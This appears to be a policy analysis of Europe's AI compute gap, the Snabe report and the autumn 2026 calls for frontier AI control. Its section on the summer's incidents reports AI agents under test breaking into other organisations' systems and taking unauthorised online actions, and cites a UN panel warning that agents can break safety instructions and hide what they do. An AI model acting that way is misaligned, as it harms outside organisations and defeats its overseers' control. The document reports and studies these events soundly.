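The EU has binding rules for frontier developers but very few such developers of its own. On 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the European Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, gave Commission President Ursula von der Leyen a report on closing the gap. According to HuffPost Greece, Snabe counted 59 major AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and two from Europe, including the United Kingdom. For 2024, Stanford University counted 40 American models, 15 Chinese and three European, all of them French, according to Mediafax's *UE va construi fabrici AI de 20 de miliarde de euro*.

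Europe has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and the EU attracted only 5% to 6% of private AI investment in the previous year, according to Key4biz's *AI industriale, presentato il piano di Snabe per l'Europa*. Snabe, whose plan for Europe the article covers, expected two American data centre sites to have more AI computing capacity than all of Europe by the end of 2026.

Snabe gave Europe "roughly 12-18 months" to establish itself as a leader in the responsible use of industrial AI, according to The Straits Times' *EU envoy sounds alarm on Europe's AI lag*. Industrial AI means AI in places such as factories, hospitals and transport, so the deadline is not for matching American models. Counting from his report, it falls between late November 2027 and the end of May 2028. Snabe had planned to report in March 2027 but published early because the technology was moving so fast.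 The Commission is taking public comments until 22 January and will review progress in March, about a third of the way to the shorter deadline.

Snabe is also chairman of the German industrial company Siemens. Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale* reports that the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, has opened an inquiry into possible conflicts of interest, and that Snabe has suspended several roles, including a seat on Google Cloud's advisory board. His figures on the gap closely match those of the UN's scientific panel, so the inquiry gives little reason to doubt them. The inquiry matters more for his advice, because industrial AI is a large part of Siemens's business.

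### What Europe is building

The Commission set out its infrastructure plans in the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* in April 2025 and has added to them since.

| Programme | How it works | Money | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI factories | Researchers and companies use supercomputers that governments help to pay for | About €600 million for the largest | 19 sites |
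| AI gigafactories | Companies build much larger sites, and public funds cover part of the cost | Up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private | Call closed on 12 November |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Public bodies choose cloud and AI services by their level of sovereignty | Steers what public bodies already spend | Proposed, not yet law |
| European Future AI Initiative | Seven countries pool computing time for a non-profit laboratory | Over €1 billion, partly in computing time | Launched on 2 December |

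#### Factories and gigafactories

The best AI factories have up to 25,000 advanced chips, while a gigafactory would have more than 100,000. In April 2025, EU officials expected three to five gigafactories at €3 billion to €5 billion each. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported on 30 July 2026 that the call for bids raised the maximum to seven. The budget reported in The News International's *EU unveils 'industrial AI blueprint' to lead global race* (2026) would pay for seven sites at about €4.3 billion each, if companies contribute the €20 billion that the EU hopes for.

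The EU took fifteen months between announcing the gigafactories and inviting bids for them. *Special Compute Zones*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, reports that the world's largest AI supercomputer took four months to build.

#### Sovereignty levels for public buyers

The Commission announced proposals on technology sovereignty in June 2026. According to The National's *Making our own choices EU announces blueprint for technology sovereignty* (2026), the EU relies on foreign suppliers for more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold over 60% of the cloud market.

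The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set sovereignty levels for the services that public bodies buy. A ministry could then demand a high level for sensitive work, such as handling medical records, and accept a lower one for its website. This would give European suppliers a more reliable market without a subsidy.

Deciding what a high level requires is the difficult part. A strict definition would exclude most of the best AI, because American companies make it. A looser one might accept a European cloud company that runs a closed American model on its own servers, but the ministry would then be exposed to another order like the one that shut down Anthropic's models in June.

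#### A prize-winning model and a new laboratory

The EU also ran the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a contest for developers of large models, which a model called EUROPA won. A contest can help produce one good model, but frontier developers replace theirs within months. EUROPA will fall behind quickly unless someone pays for its successors.

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris on 2 December. The French president's office called it "historic" in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The founders value the first phase at more than €1 billion, but not all of this is money. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reported that private partners had committed €800 million over five years in a mix of funding, computing time and engineering support. The founders have not disclosed how much of the €800 million is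 cash.

The seven governments are also considering whether to provide 100 million hours of graphics-chip time each year for five years. This equals about 11,400 chips running nonstop, or roughly a ninth of one gigafactory. The laboratory would also need enough of those chips in one place at the same time, because large experiments don't run well on machines scattered across seven countries.

The governments plan to put their computing time into a consortium, which will own the laboratory. The laboratory will hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

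The laboratory probably won't try to build a rival to ChatGPT, although Telecompaper described it as working on frontier models. Its founders want it to study new training methods, simulation and models of the physical world, which predict how a scene will change after an action. This seems a sensible use of a small budget, because Europe can't afford to copy what the leading companies do now but might find something they have neglected. The founders also promise open science, although they have not yet decided how to license the models.

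#### Companies' own projects

At the same summit in Paris, eight companies (Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens) presented joint projects. In one of them, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral will build computing capacity in Europe. The French presidency estimated that the projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap* reported that the projects do not yet have final funding plans. The Commission is also preparing a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which could invest in companies working on AI, chips or space.

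### The arithmetic of 15%

Snabe wants Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, up from under 5%. A group of economists, former politicians and AI researchers had proposed the same target in September. Mesazhi's *Evropa ka 12-18 muaj kohë për mbetur në garë* called the target modest next to the American and Chinese shares. But Europe's capacity would have to grow three times as fast as the world total.

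Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing capacity and Europe has five. If the world total stayed the same, Europe would need 15 units to reach a 15 percent share, three times what it has. If the total grew tenfold, Europe would need 150 units, thirty times what it has. In general, if world capacity grows by a factor of *g*, Europe's must grow by a factor of 3*g*. To grow thirtyfold in the four years to the end of 2030, Europe would have to multiply its capacity by about 2.3 every year.

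The Commission aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones submission*. If Europe tripled its AI capacity while the world's grew tenfold, its share would fall from 5% to 1.5%. The goal covers all data centres, and AI capacity could grow faster than the rest, but it would have to grow ten times as much as the goal implies. RAND, an American research organisation, therefore advised the EU to set its targets as a percentage of world capacity.

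Forecasts imply a slightly easier task than the tenfold example. AI data centres are usually measured by the electrical power they need. *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe in 2031, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects 300 gigawatts (GW) of AI computing worldwide by 2030. Europe would need 15% of this, or 45 GW. Snabe's comparison with the two American sites suggests that Europe has less than 2.4 GW today, so its capacity would have to grow about nineteenfold.

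Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts and convened the September group, also said that Europe needs another 45 GW. According to Krone's *Experten-Papier*, she put the investment at about €1.3 trillion, or roughly €29 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the whole €30 billion gigafactory programme would pay for about 1 GW, a little over 2% of the 45 GW.

Large American companies spend far more. Kratsios puts the four largest AI companies' infrastructure spending this year at nearly $700 billion, an average of about $175 billion each. At that rate, one company spends the equivalent of the EU's €10 billion in public money in just over three weeks, and the full €30 billion in about ten. The EU's money will also be spread over several years.

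The September group asked Europe to commit €100 billion and attract €1.5 trillion from private investors, according to Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026). That is €15 of private money for every euro the group wants Europe to commit, compared with the €2 hoped for under the gigafactory call. Schnitzer said European companies could not bear the cost alone, so the EU would have to bring in more foreign investment.

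Much of that foreign money would probably come from American cloud companies. Europe could then reach 15% while American firms owned most of the new machines. Europe would still gain construction work, tax revenue and faster service for its customers, but this would not be the European AI von der Leyen had in mind when she complained in Paris that the United States and China had begun to "restrict access to advanced technologies".

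With the money available so far, Europe won't reach 15% by 2030, and even keeping its present 5% would be hard. On the 300 GW forecast, 5% would take 15 GW, about one and a half times the power that all of Europe's data centres, for AI and everything else, needed in 2024.

### Build frontier models or put AI to work?

Europe can't afford to build everything, so it has to choose what to build first. Snabe would concentrate on industry. He told the Financial Times that Europe has strong engineering and a huge amount of good industrial data, Mediafax reported. Companies train chatbots mostly on public internet text, so no developer has much of an advantage in data. But a company that has made turbines for decades has private records of how they wear out and fail. Snabe argued that building applications with such records would create more value and cost less than competing with the largest models.

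His report names six priority sectors: health, transport, farming and food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. He wants companies to pool data under standard contracts that settle who owns the resulting models and how the companies share the benefits. He asks for faster certification of AI systems and common rules for self-driving vehicles across the 27 member states. The report also covers Europe's own technology, including models, computing power and chips. Key4biz described the aim as building enough European capacity to keep a choice of suppliers, without trying to build every part of the supply chain.

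The September group published its ideas in *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Schnitzer, Privitera, Aghion and colleagues, 2026). The best-known contributors are Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Margrethe Vestager, who ran EU competition policy for a decade. News reports emphasised the call for more data centres and warnings that Europe was falling behind, so the document can look like the opposite of Snabe's.

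But the group does not want a European ChatGPT either. According to *Evropa a špičková AI* (Nič, 2026), the group estimated that a serious attempt to reach the frontier would cost around €800 billion in the first three years. That is about 800 times the announced value of EFAI. The yearly cost, about €270 billion, is well over one and a half times what an average member of the American four spends. Schnitzer and colleagues discuss a European frontier project, but because of its cost they concentrate on guaranteed access to foreign models.

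The two reports are therefore closer than they first appear. Both want 15% of world computing capacity by 2030, and neither recommends racing the American companies no matter how much it costs. They differ mostly in what they cover. Snabe's report is mainly about AI adoption, which Schnitzer and colleagues left out of their strategy. They pay more attention than Snabe does to AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems.

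The difference in emphasis still matters, because the better strategy depends on how good general models become at industrial work. If a general model can read a turbine maker's records and diagnose faults as well as a specialised model, European manufacturers will want the general one, and their factories will come to depend on American or Chinese developers. If factories need small, fast models that run on site without sending data abroad, Snabe's strategy is much safer. Many companies will probably use a general model to design a part or write software and a small one to control the machine. Europe would then need secure access to frontier models as well as specialised models of its own.

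The September strategy has many distinguished contributors, but Schnitzer and colleagues say that it is not a consensus document and that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. The council that reviewed it includes Daron Acemoglu, whose forecast of AI's effect on productivity is among the lowest, and Yoshua Bengio, who has warned about catastrophic risks for years. They may have agreed that Europe should prepare but disagreed about what to expect.

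#### Who would guarantee access?

The American export order of 12 June showed that a contract with an American company does not guarantee access. Europe would need some way to make cutting it off harmful to the United States.

RAND advised the EU to build infrastructure important enough to AI that it could bargain for continued access to computing power and frontier models, rather than try to make everything from chips to models at home. It called this "strategic indispensability". Experts consulted by the Commission's AI Office also discussed Europe's sources of leverage and its work with trusted partners (European Commission, *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness*, 2026).

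ASML's chip-printing machines are Europe's obvious source of leverage. Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one* (2026) reports that the September strategy proposes that an alliance of willing member states use such chokepoints. But ASML earns only about 1% of its revenue in Europe, and its most advanced machines go almost entirely to the United States and East Asia, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). Stopping those sales would hurt one of Europe's most important companies and the factories that supply Europe's chips.

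The threat would also take effect slowly, because chip makers could keep using the machines they already have until those needed servicing. It might discourage Washington from a long cut-off, but it would not help a bank that lost its AI model one evening in June. The United States is also putting pressure on ASML. Congress is working on the MATCH Act, which would further restrict the company's sales and servicing in China, and the French and Dutch governments oppose it.

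### Chips, electricity and foreign owners

The EU's plans depend heavily on American chips. The gigafactories would need hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips, and even EFAI has an American chip designer, AMD, as a founding partner. Every new gigafactory would make Trump's threat to limit chip exports over digital rules more serious for Europe.

Snabe proposes a privately funded European chip design centre that would produce its first designs by 2028 and help European companies get chips suited to robots, cars and aircraft. Someone would still have to manufacture the chips, and the most advanced factories are mostly in Taiwan. The June package aims to double the EU's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030, at an estimated cost of €120 billion. But that market includes chips for cars, phones and household appliances, so the EU could reach the target and still import nearly all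 the chips in its AI data centres.

Electricity also costs more in Europe. Draghi's report on competitiveness found that European companies paid two to three times as much for power as American ones. This matters less for an AI data centre than the ratio suggests. A 1 GW site running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so if each cost €50 more than in the United States, its power would cost about €440 million more a year. At Schnitzer's prices, building the site would cost €29 billion, or €5.8 billion a year over five years. The extra power cost would add around 8% to that yearly figure.

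Getting connected to the grid is the larger problem. The Centre for Future Generations found that limited energy infrastructure was the industry's biggest concern, followed by permits, which can delay a project for over four years. A company that applied in December 2026 and was delayed that long could not start building until after 2030. The think tank proposes special compute zones with faster permits, and RAND has made a similar suggestion. Faster permits cost much less than subsidies, so they may be the most useful step governments could take toward the 15% target. Local residents may object, as many American voters have.

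Foreign companies can also buy European AI companies. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014, and DeepMind now develops Google's Gemini models. Cohere, a Canadian developer, has bought Aleph Alpha, a German start-up that many people in Germany had hoped would rival OpenAI. A Canadian owner is probably less of a worry for Europe than an American one, since the United States government has more power to cut off an American company's services. But a German company will no longer decide what Aleph Alpha builds next.

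Mistral has some protection from a foreign takeover. ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025 and another €400 million in September 2026, which made it the largest shareholder with about 11%, IO+ reported. That stake can't block a sale on its own, but a large European shareholder that wants Mistral to stay independent makes a foreign takeover less likely. The planned equity fund could do the same for smaller companies.

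Ownership also affects supervision. When a foreign group buys a European start-up, the start-up's researchers may move to the parent company's laboratory, where the AI Office cannot conduct searches.

### Would a stronger Europe make agreement easier?

The Centre for Future Generations argues in *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* that Europe needs to be able to develop and evaluate frontier systems itself if it wants to shape global rules. The Commission's reliance on OpenAI and Anthropic for facts about this summer's AI escapes gives this argument some support, because a government that cannot judge a developer's claims is in a weak position to negotiate rules for that developer.

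But evaluating models costs much less than building them. Britain's institute became a respected tester of leading models on a small budget, without a British-owned frontier company to learn from. The AI Office mainly lacks engineers, and hiring them would take a tiny part of the gigafactory budget. Krone reported that Schnitzer and colleagues recommend bringing frontier expertise into EU institutions and want Europe to become the world leader in testing and safety technology. Such technology would be useful well beyond Europe, because no government yet has a reliable way to check on a rival's training.

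Hosting more data centres could help Europe enforce its AI rules. If American companies trained their models in Europe, AI Office officials could inspect the training on site. Governments could also make inspection a condition of fast permits or public funding.

Companies could avoid this by training their models outside Europe and using their European sites to answer customers' questions. Governments that need €1.5 trillion from private investors may also hesitate to impose conditions. Competition for investment has weakened AI rules elsewhere, and it would put the same pressure on rules for European data centres.

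A third contender might instead make restraint harder. An agreement to limit training is already difficult for the United States and China. If Europe also had a frontier developer, each of the three would have to check on two rivals, and an agreement between any two could fail because of the third. European companies might also publish their models' weights, as Mistral has often done, which would make the most capable systems harder to control.

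This concern is minor for now. Trump and Xi compare their countries with each other, and a European developer well behind both gives neither of them a new reason to hurry. EFAI's 11,400 chips are too few to worry OpenAI. The gigafactories might not even add much to the world's AI capacity at first, because chip factories can produce only so many advanced chips a year, and Europe's purchases would leave fewer for other buyers. Over several years, the extra demand would encourage manufacturers to expand. An €800 billion project to reach the frontier would be much more disruptive, but no government has offered to pay for one.

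A more immediate risk is that European AI companies will weaken European rules. The eight companies in Paris asked for looser regulation, not subsidies, according to IO+. France and Germany had made a similar request on the companies' behalf while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Europe would fall behind if it did not simplify its rules and innovate faster. Snabe also recommends simpler rules, but his ten priorities include AI governance, with an emphasis on letting users audit systems and choose between suppliers.

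The EU can simplify the rules for an AI system that inspects welds without changing the duties of frontier developers, and the Digital Omnibus largely kept the two separate. Keeping them separate will be harder if Mistral grows and European jobs and public shareholders come to depend on it. The Commission would then be supervising a developer that it also wanted to succeed, a conflict the American government already has with its own companies.

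Countries could reduce both risks by building AI together. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund and run jointly. It also proposes partnerships with other states that could act as a bridge between the United States and China. The governments overseeing a joint laboratory would have to agree on who may see the weights and when a model is safe to publish. An international agreement would have to settle some of the same questions. EFAI could test the idea on a small scale, because its consortium is open to more countries and has not yet settled its publication rules.

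The EU could also seek inspection rights in its contracts with the winning gigafactory bidders, as the call for bids has only just closed. Officials could then practise checking what a large data centre is doing. American and Chinese negotiators have not yet worked out how to do this in each other's countries.

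## Did the calls for control in autumn 2026 change anything?

Politicians made four prominent calls for control between 16 September and 23 November 2026, but by early December none appears to have produced a new legal power, a budget or negotiations on binding rules. European leaders were asking for more control over the kind of model that gigafactories could train while the European Union was inviting bids for those sites. The Delhi declaration in February had not used the word "risk", but by November dozens of governments had signed texts about keeping AI under human control.

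### The summer's incidents

The calls followed a summer in which AI agents under test broke into other organisations' computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running with reduced safeguards during tests of their hacking ability. Most of the activity came from a research model kept for internal use. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" because it showed that highly capable agents without proper safeguards could get round technical controls and do dangerous things nobody had told them to do. Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until four days later.

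Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its models reached three organisations' systems because someone had misconfigured an outside contractor's test environment. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate case from its own tests, in which it deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

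OpenAI and Anthropic had weakened or removed the models' safeguards for these tests, so the incidents are poor evidence about the products the public uses. They are better evidence about containment, because leading developers and a respected government institute all ran tests in which a model went beyond what they had authorised.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face case on 21 September. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had come together. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly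 break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat that uncertainty as reassuring.

People inside the industry also warned about AI. The Straits Times reported that on 8 September former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance above 10%. Days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta want to keep accelerating, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

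AI companies had also called for an international watchdog before the politicians did, with OpenAI joining Anthropic in June. Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog* reported that Anthropic based its case on internal evidence that AI models were helping to train their successors, which could speed up progress and make it harder for people to stay in control.

### Four calls in ten weeks

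| Call | Who backed it | Coverage | Bindingness | Verification | Consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Von der Leyen's speech, 16 September | The Commission's president | Partial: EU law reaches models sold in Europe | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Call for Control, 21 September | 22 leaders, later 32 states and the Commission | Fails: no US or China | Fails | Proposed for a future institution | Fails |
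| Paris Call, 9 November | 6 states and 10 companies, later 18 leaders and 11 companies | Partial: OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but not the US, China, Google or Meta at launch | Fails | Partial: companies promise access for outside experts | Fails |
| Bridgetown Call, 23 November | The UN and Barbados as hosts | Fails: no sign of US or Chinese commitment | Fails | Proposed for a future framework | Fails |

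#### Von der Leyen on pacing

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen used her State of the Union address to call for pacing the development of frontier models because they could be so disruptive. She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Members of the European Parliament were divided on the idea. Sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

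The sceptics are right about training, because the AI Act gives the Commission no power to delay a training run in California. Pacing training would therefore require action by the American government or the companies themselves. But of the people who called for control that autumn, only von der Leyen runs an institution with legal powers over frontier developers, and she could at least use those powers firmly.

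#### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched their call five days later, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Kazakhstan, which had already joined both the American and the Chinese alliances, also signed. The United States, China, Britain and France were missing (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said 32 states and the Commission had signed by late November (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*).

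The signatories declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They asked companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents, but did not ask for a slowdown. They also wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and to evaluations they could trust.

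The leaders who signed asked companies for mandatory testing, but a company can only promise to test its own models, and only a government can require its competitors to do the same. The leaders could have promised to pass testing laws in their own countries, but they did not. EU members could reasonably answer that the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to test them, but most of the other signatories have no such law.

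#### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people, some by video. Altman, Amodei and Arthur Mensch of Mistral took part, along with the US Treasury Secretary and the leaders of Britain, Japan and several other countries, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

Seven companies took part in the meeting, but ten signed the declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the ten companies with six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and four civil society groups. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that Google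 and Meta had not signed. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

This was the most specific of the four calls. ABC Color reported that frontier developers promised to:

- tell the public what their models can do, where they fall short and which risks are known;
- let qualified independent experts evaluate the models;
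- set up ways to interrupt a model while it is running;
- strengthen their internal oversight.

Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Both groups agreed to improve early warnings of serious incidents and to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a public repository. They will also study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

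The signatories also committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". This commitment is meant to apply throughout a model's life, so on paper it covers the testing stage, where the summer's incidents happened and which both the AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty largely exempt. But its strength depends on what the national authority requires. A developer answering to the AI Office has real standards to meet. In the United States, the federal testing body works only by agreement with companies, so there may be few federal standards to comply with.

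Two official copies of the declaration say that the participants saw an urgent need for "tangible and immediate results" in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The copy in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "verification", though the difference may be only an editing slip. The lack of enforcement matters more. According to Libnanews (2026), the French presidency announced neither a timetable nor sanctions.

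Macron later told the Bridgetown summit that agreeing to the call's principles should be a condition for access to markets. That could change companies' behaviour, since none would lightly give up Europe's customers. France could not impose this condition alone, though, because the EU makes most of the rules for its single market, and the existing AI Act does not require companies to sign anything.

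#### Bridgetown

The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. There, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", and he wanted them to finish developing it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

The framework would include common safety measures, coordinated testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of frontier models, as UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* summarised it. Gill explained before the summit that it would be a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. Guterres said he did not assume a "one-size-fits-all model" and wanted assessments that countries could compare, according to WAM's *UN chief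 urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

The hosts' closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, is mostly about building AI capacity rather than controlling AI. Xinhua reported that it urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in that capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed that countries in a region share pools of graphics chips. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in one speech that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" and that it needed to spread faster in poorer countries.

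The gap in capacity is also a safety problem. Gill cited the *World Development Report 2026*, which counts 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. A country without such a team would struggle to notice that a foreign AI agent had entered a local bank's network, let alone report it. Guterres has proposed a global capacity fund with about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the closing document names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

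Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley wants her government to be able to switch off any AI system it buys, as a condition of purchase. When Washington forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June, the supplier's government had the power to cut off access, and Mottley wants the buyer to have that power too. A small state could write this condition into its own contracts without waiting for the UN. It would not help if somebody else's agent attacked a Barbadian bank, and in that case Mottley wants the laboratory that made the agent to pay.

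### The proposed institution and its thresholds

In the autumn's most ambitious proposal, the signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian call asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that should be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Guterres welcomed the idea the same day, in a post quoted by Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), but only member states can create such an institution.

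Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear sites under legally binding agreements and can report violations to the UN Security Council. The wording of the call is much weaker, because an institution could "enable" verification by inspecting companies or merely by publishing test methods for others to use. News reports sometimes made the proposal sound firmer than it is. For example, cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* described a body that would set binding standards and carry out checks itself.

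A capability threshold is a level of skill at a dangerous task, such as breaking into well-defended computers without human help. The AI Act and the FRONTIER Act instead use computing thresholds, which are easier to apply because a developer knows before a training run starts roughly how many operations it will take. But computing is a crude guide to danger, and gets cruder as training methods improve. A capability threshold measures the danger itself, but it requires testing a model that already exists.

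The order of events is therefore a problem. If a company's own tests showed that a model it had trained had crossed the line, the company would have to tell the institution, which would call a meeting of governments to discuss a model whose weights were already on a server. In July's case, moreover, OpenAI was not offering the public the model behind most of the activity, so a threshold that companies had to check only before release would not have applied to it. To catch such a model, the institution would need either to require companies to report what they build for internal use or to have inspectors who could find out.

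Governments would also have to agree on where to set the threshold. The United States already has one for hacking ability, under Executive Order 14409, but it is secret. Hindustan Times pointed out that the call specifies no thresholds and does not establish an agency or compulsory testing. The text also doesn't settle what states could do once they had met. If they could only talk, the institution would have about as much power as the UN's Global Dialogue, though with clearer criteria for when to meet.

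### Acts and statements

It is hard to credit the calls for control with any of the concrete steps taken in the same months. The European Commission began requesting information under the AI Act in August, before von der Leyen's speech. Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel three days after the Finnish-Norwegian call, but the United States and China had arranged those talks in May. The White House accord of 29 September responded to the same alarm, but Trump had brought the companies together himself, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

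The promises made in the calls have not yet been fulfilled. The Paris signatories have not announced when their repository will open or who will receive incident reports. Britain, whose prime minister attended the meeting, plans to put AI at the forefront of its G20 presidency in 2027, Libnanews reported. Guterres leaves office at the end of December. After that, he can pursue his one-year deadline only by recommending the subject to his successor, which he has said he will do.

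Ten weeks is too short a time to expect a treaty. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons have just been extended again, this time to 2028, according to an Associated Press report cited by Berliner Zeitung. But a government could set up a confidential address for whistleblowers in weeks.

Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the calls are a distraction. He told cash.ch that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, and that politicians were losing control of the companies rather than of the technology. He would rather Europe and the United States enforced their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

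Spielkamp is right that existing law is the fastest tool, and the Commission's planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic will test it. But the law has gaps that affect these incidents. Lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers a model in testing. Hacking laws usually punish people who meant to break in, and prosecutors would struggle to show intent when agents did something their developer had tried to prevent. Enforcement in Europe and America also would not reach a Chinese laboratory. These limits don't justify waiting for a treaty before enforcing existing law.

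A wider range of governments became willing to talk about losing control of AI. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September, compared with three in 2017. According to the French presidency, the Paris Call was the first declaration to bring together commitments from AI companies in support of a coordinated international response. These are changes in what people say, and they have not yet reached the United States, which has the most frontier developers. In Shenzhen, ten days after his Treasury Secretary attended the Paris meeting, Trump repeated his opposition to global rules.

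### Slowing down alone

Companies have done more than governments to slow AI development. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI delayed some frontier training runs and said it would slow capability gains when its safeguards needed time to catch up. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), Anthropic also temporarily halted training after its own incidents.

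Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend, and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Smaller-scale research continues.

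These are concrete actions with a commercial cost. Pausing releases keeps a model away from criminals, but it does not protect against an agent that misbehaves inside the company, as OpenAI's did. The 14-day wait is more relevant to the race, because AI does a growing share of the research that produces the next model.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

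An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose Anthropic had a one in three chance of being the first company to build a dangerous capability, and that in those cases its nearest rival was three weeks behind. If Anthropic waits six weeks, the rival gets there first, and the capability arrives only three weeks later than it would have. In the other two-thirds of cases, a rival was already ahead, so waiting causes no delay. The average delay is one week. It would be shorter if Anthropic made up part of the lost time, which is plausible while its smaller experiments continue.

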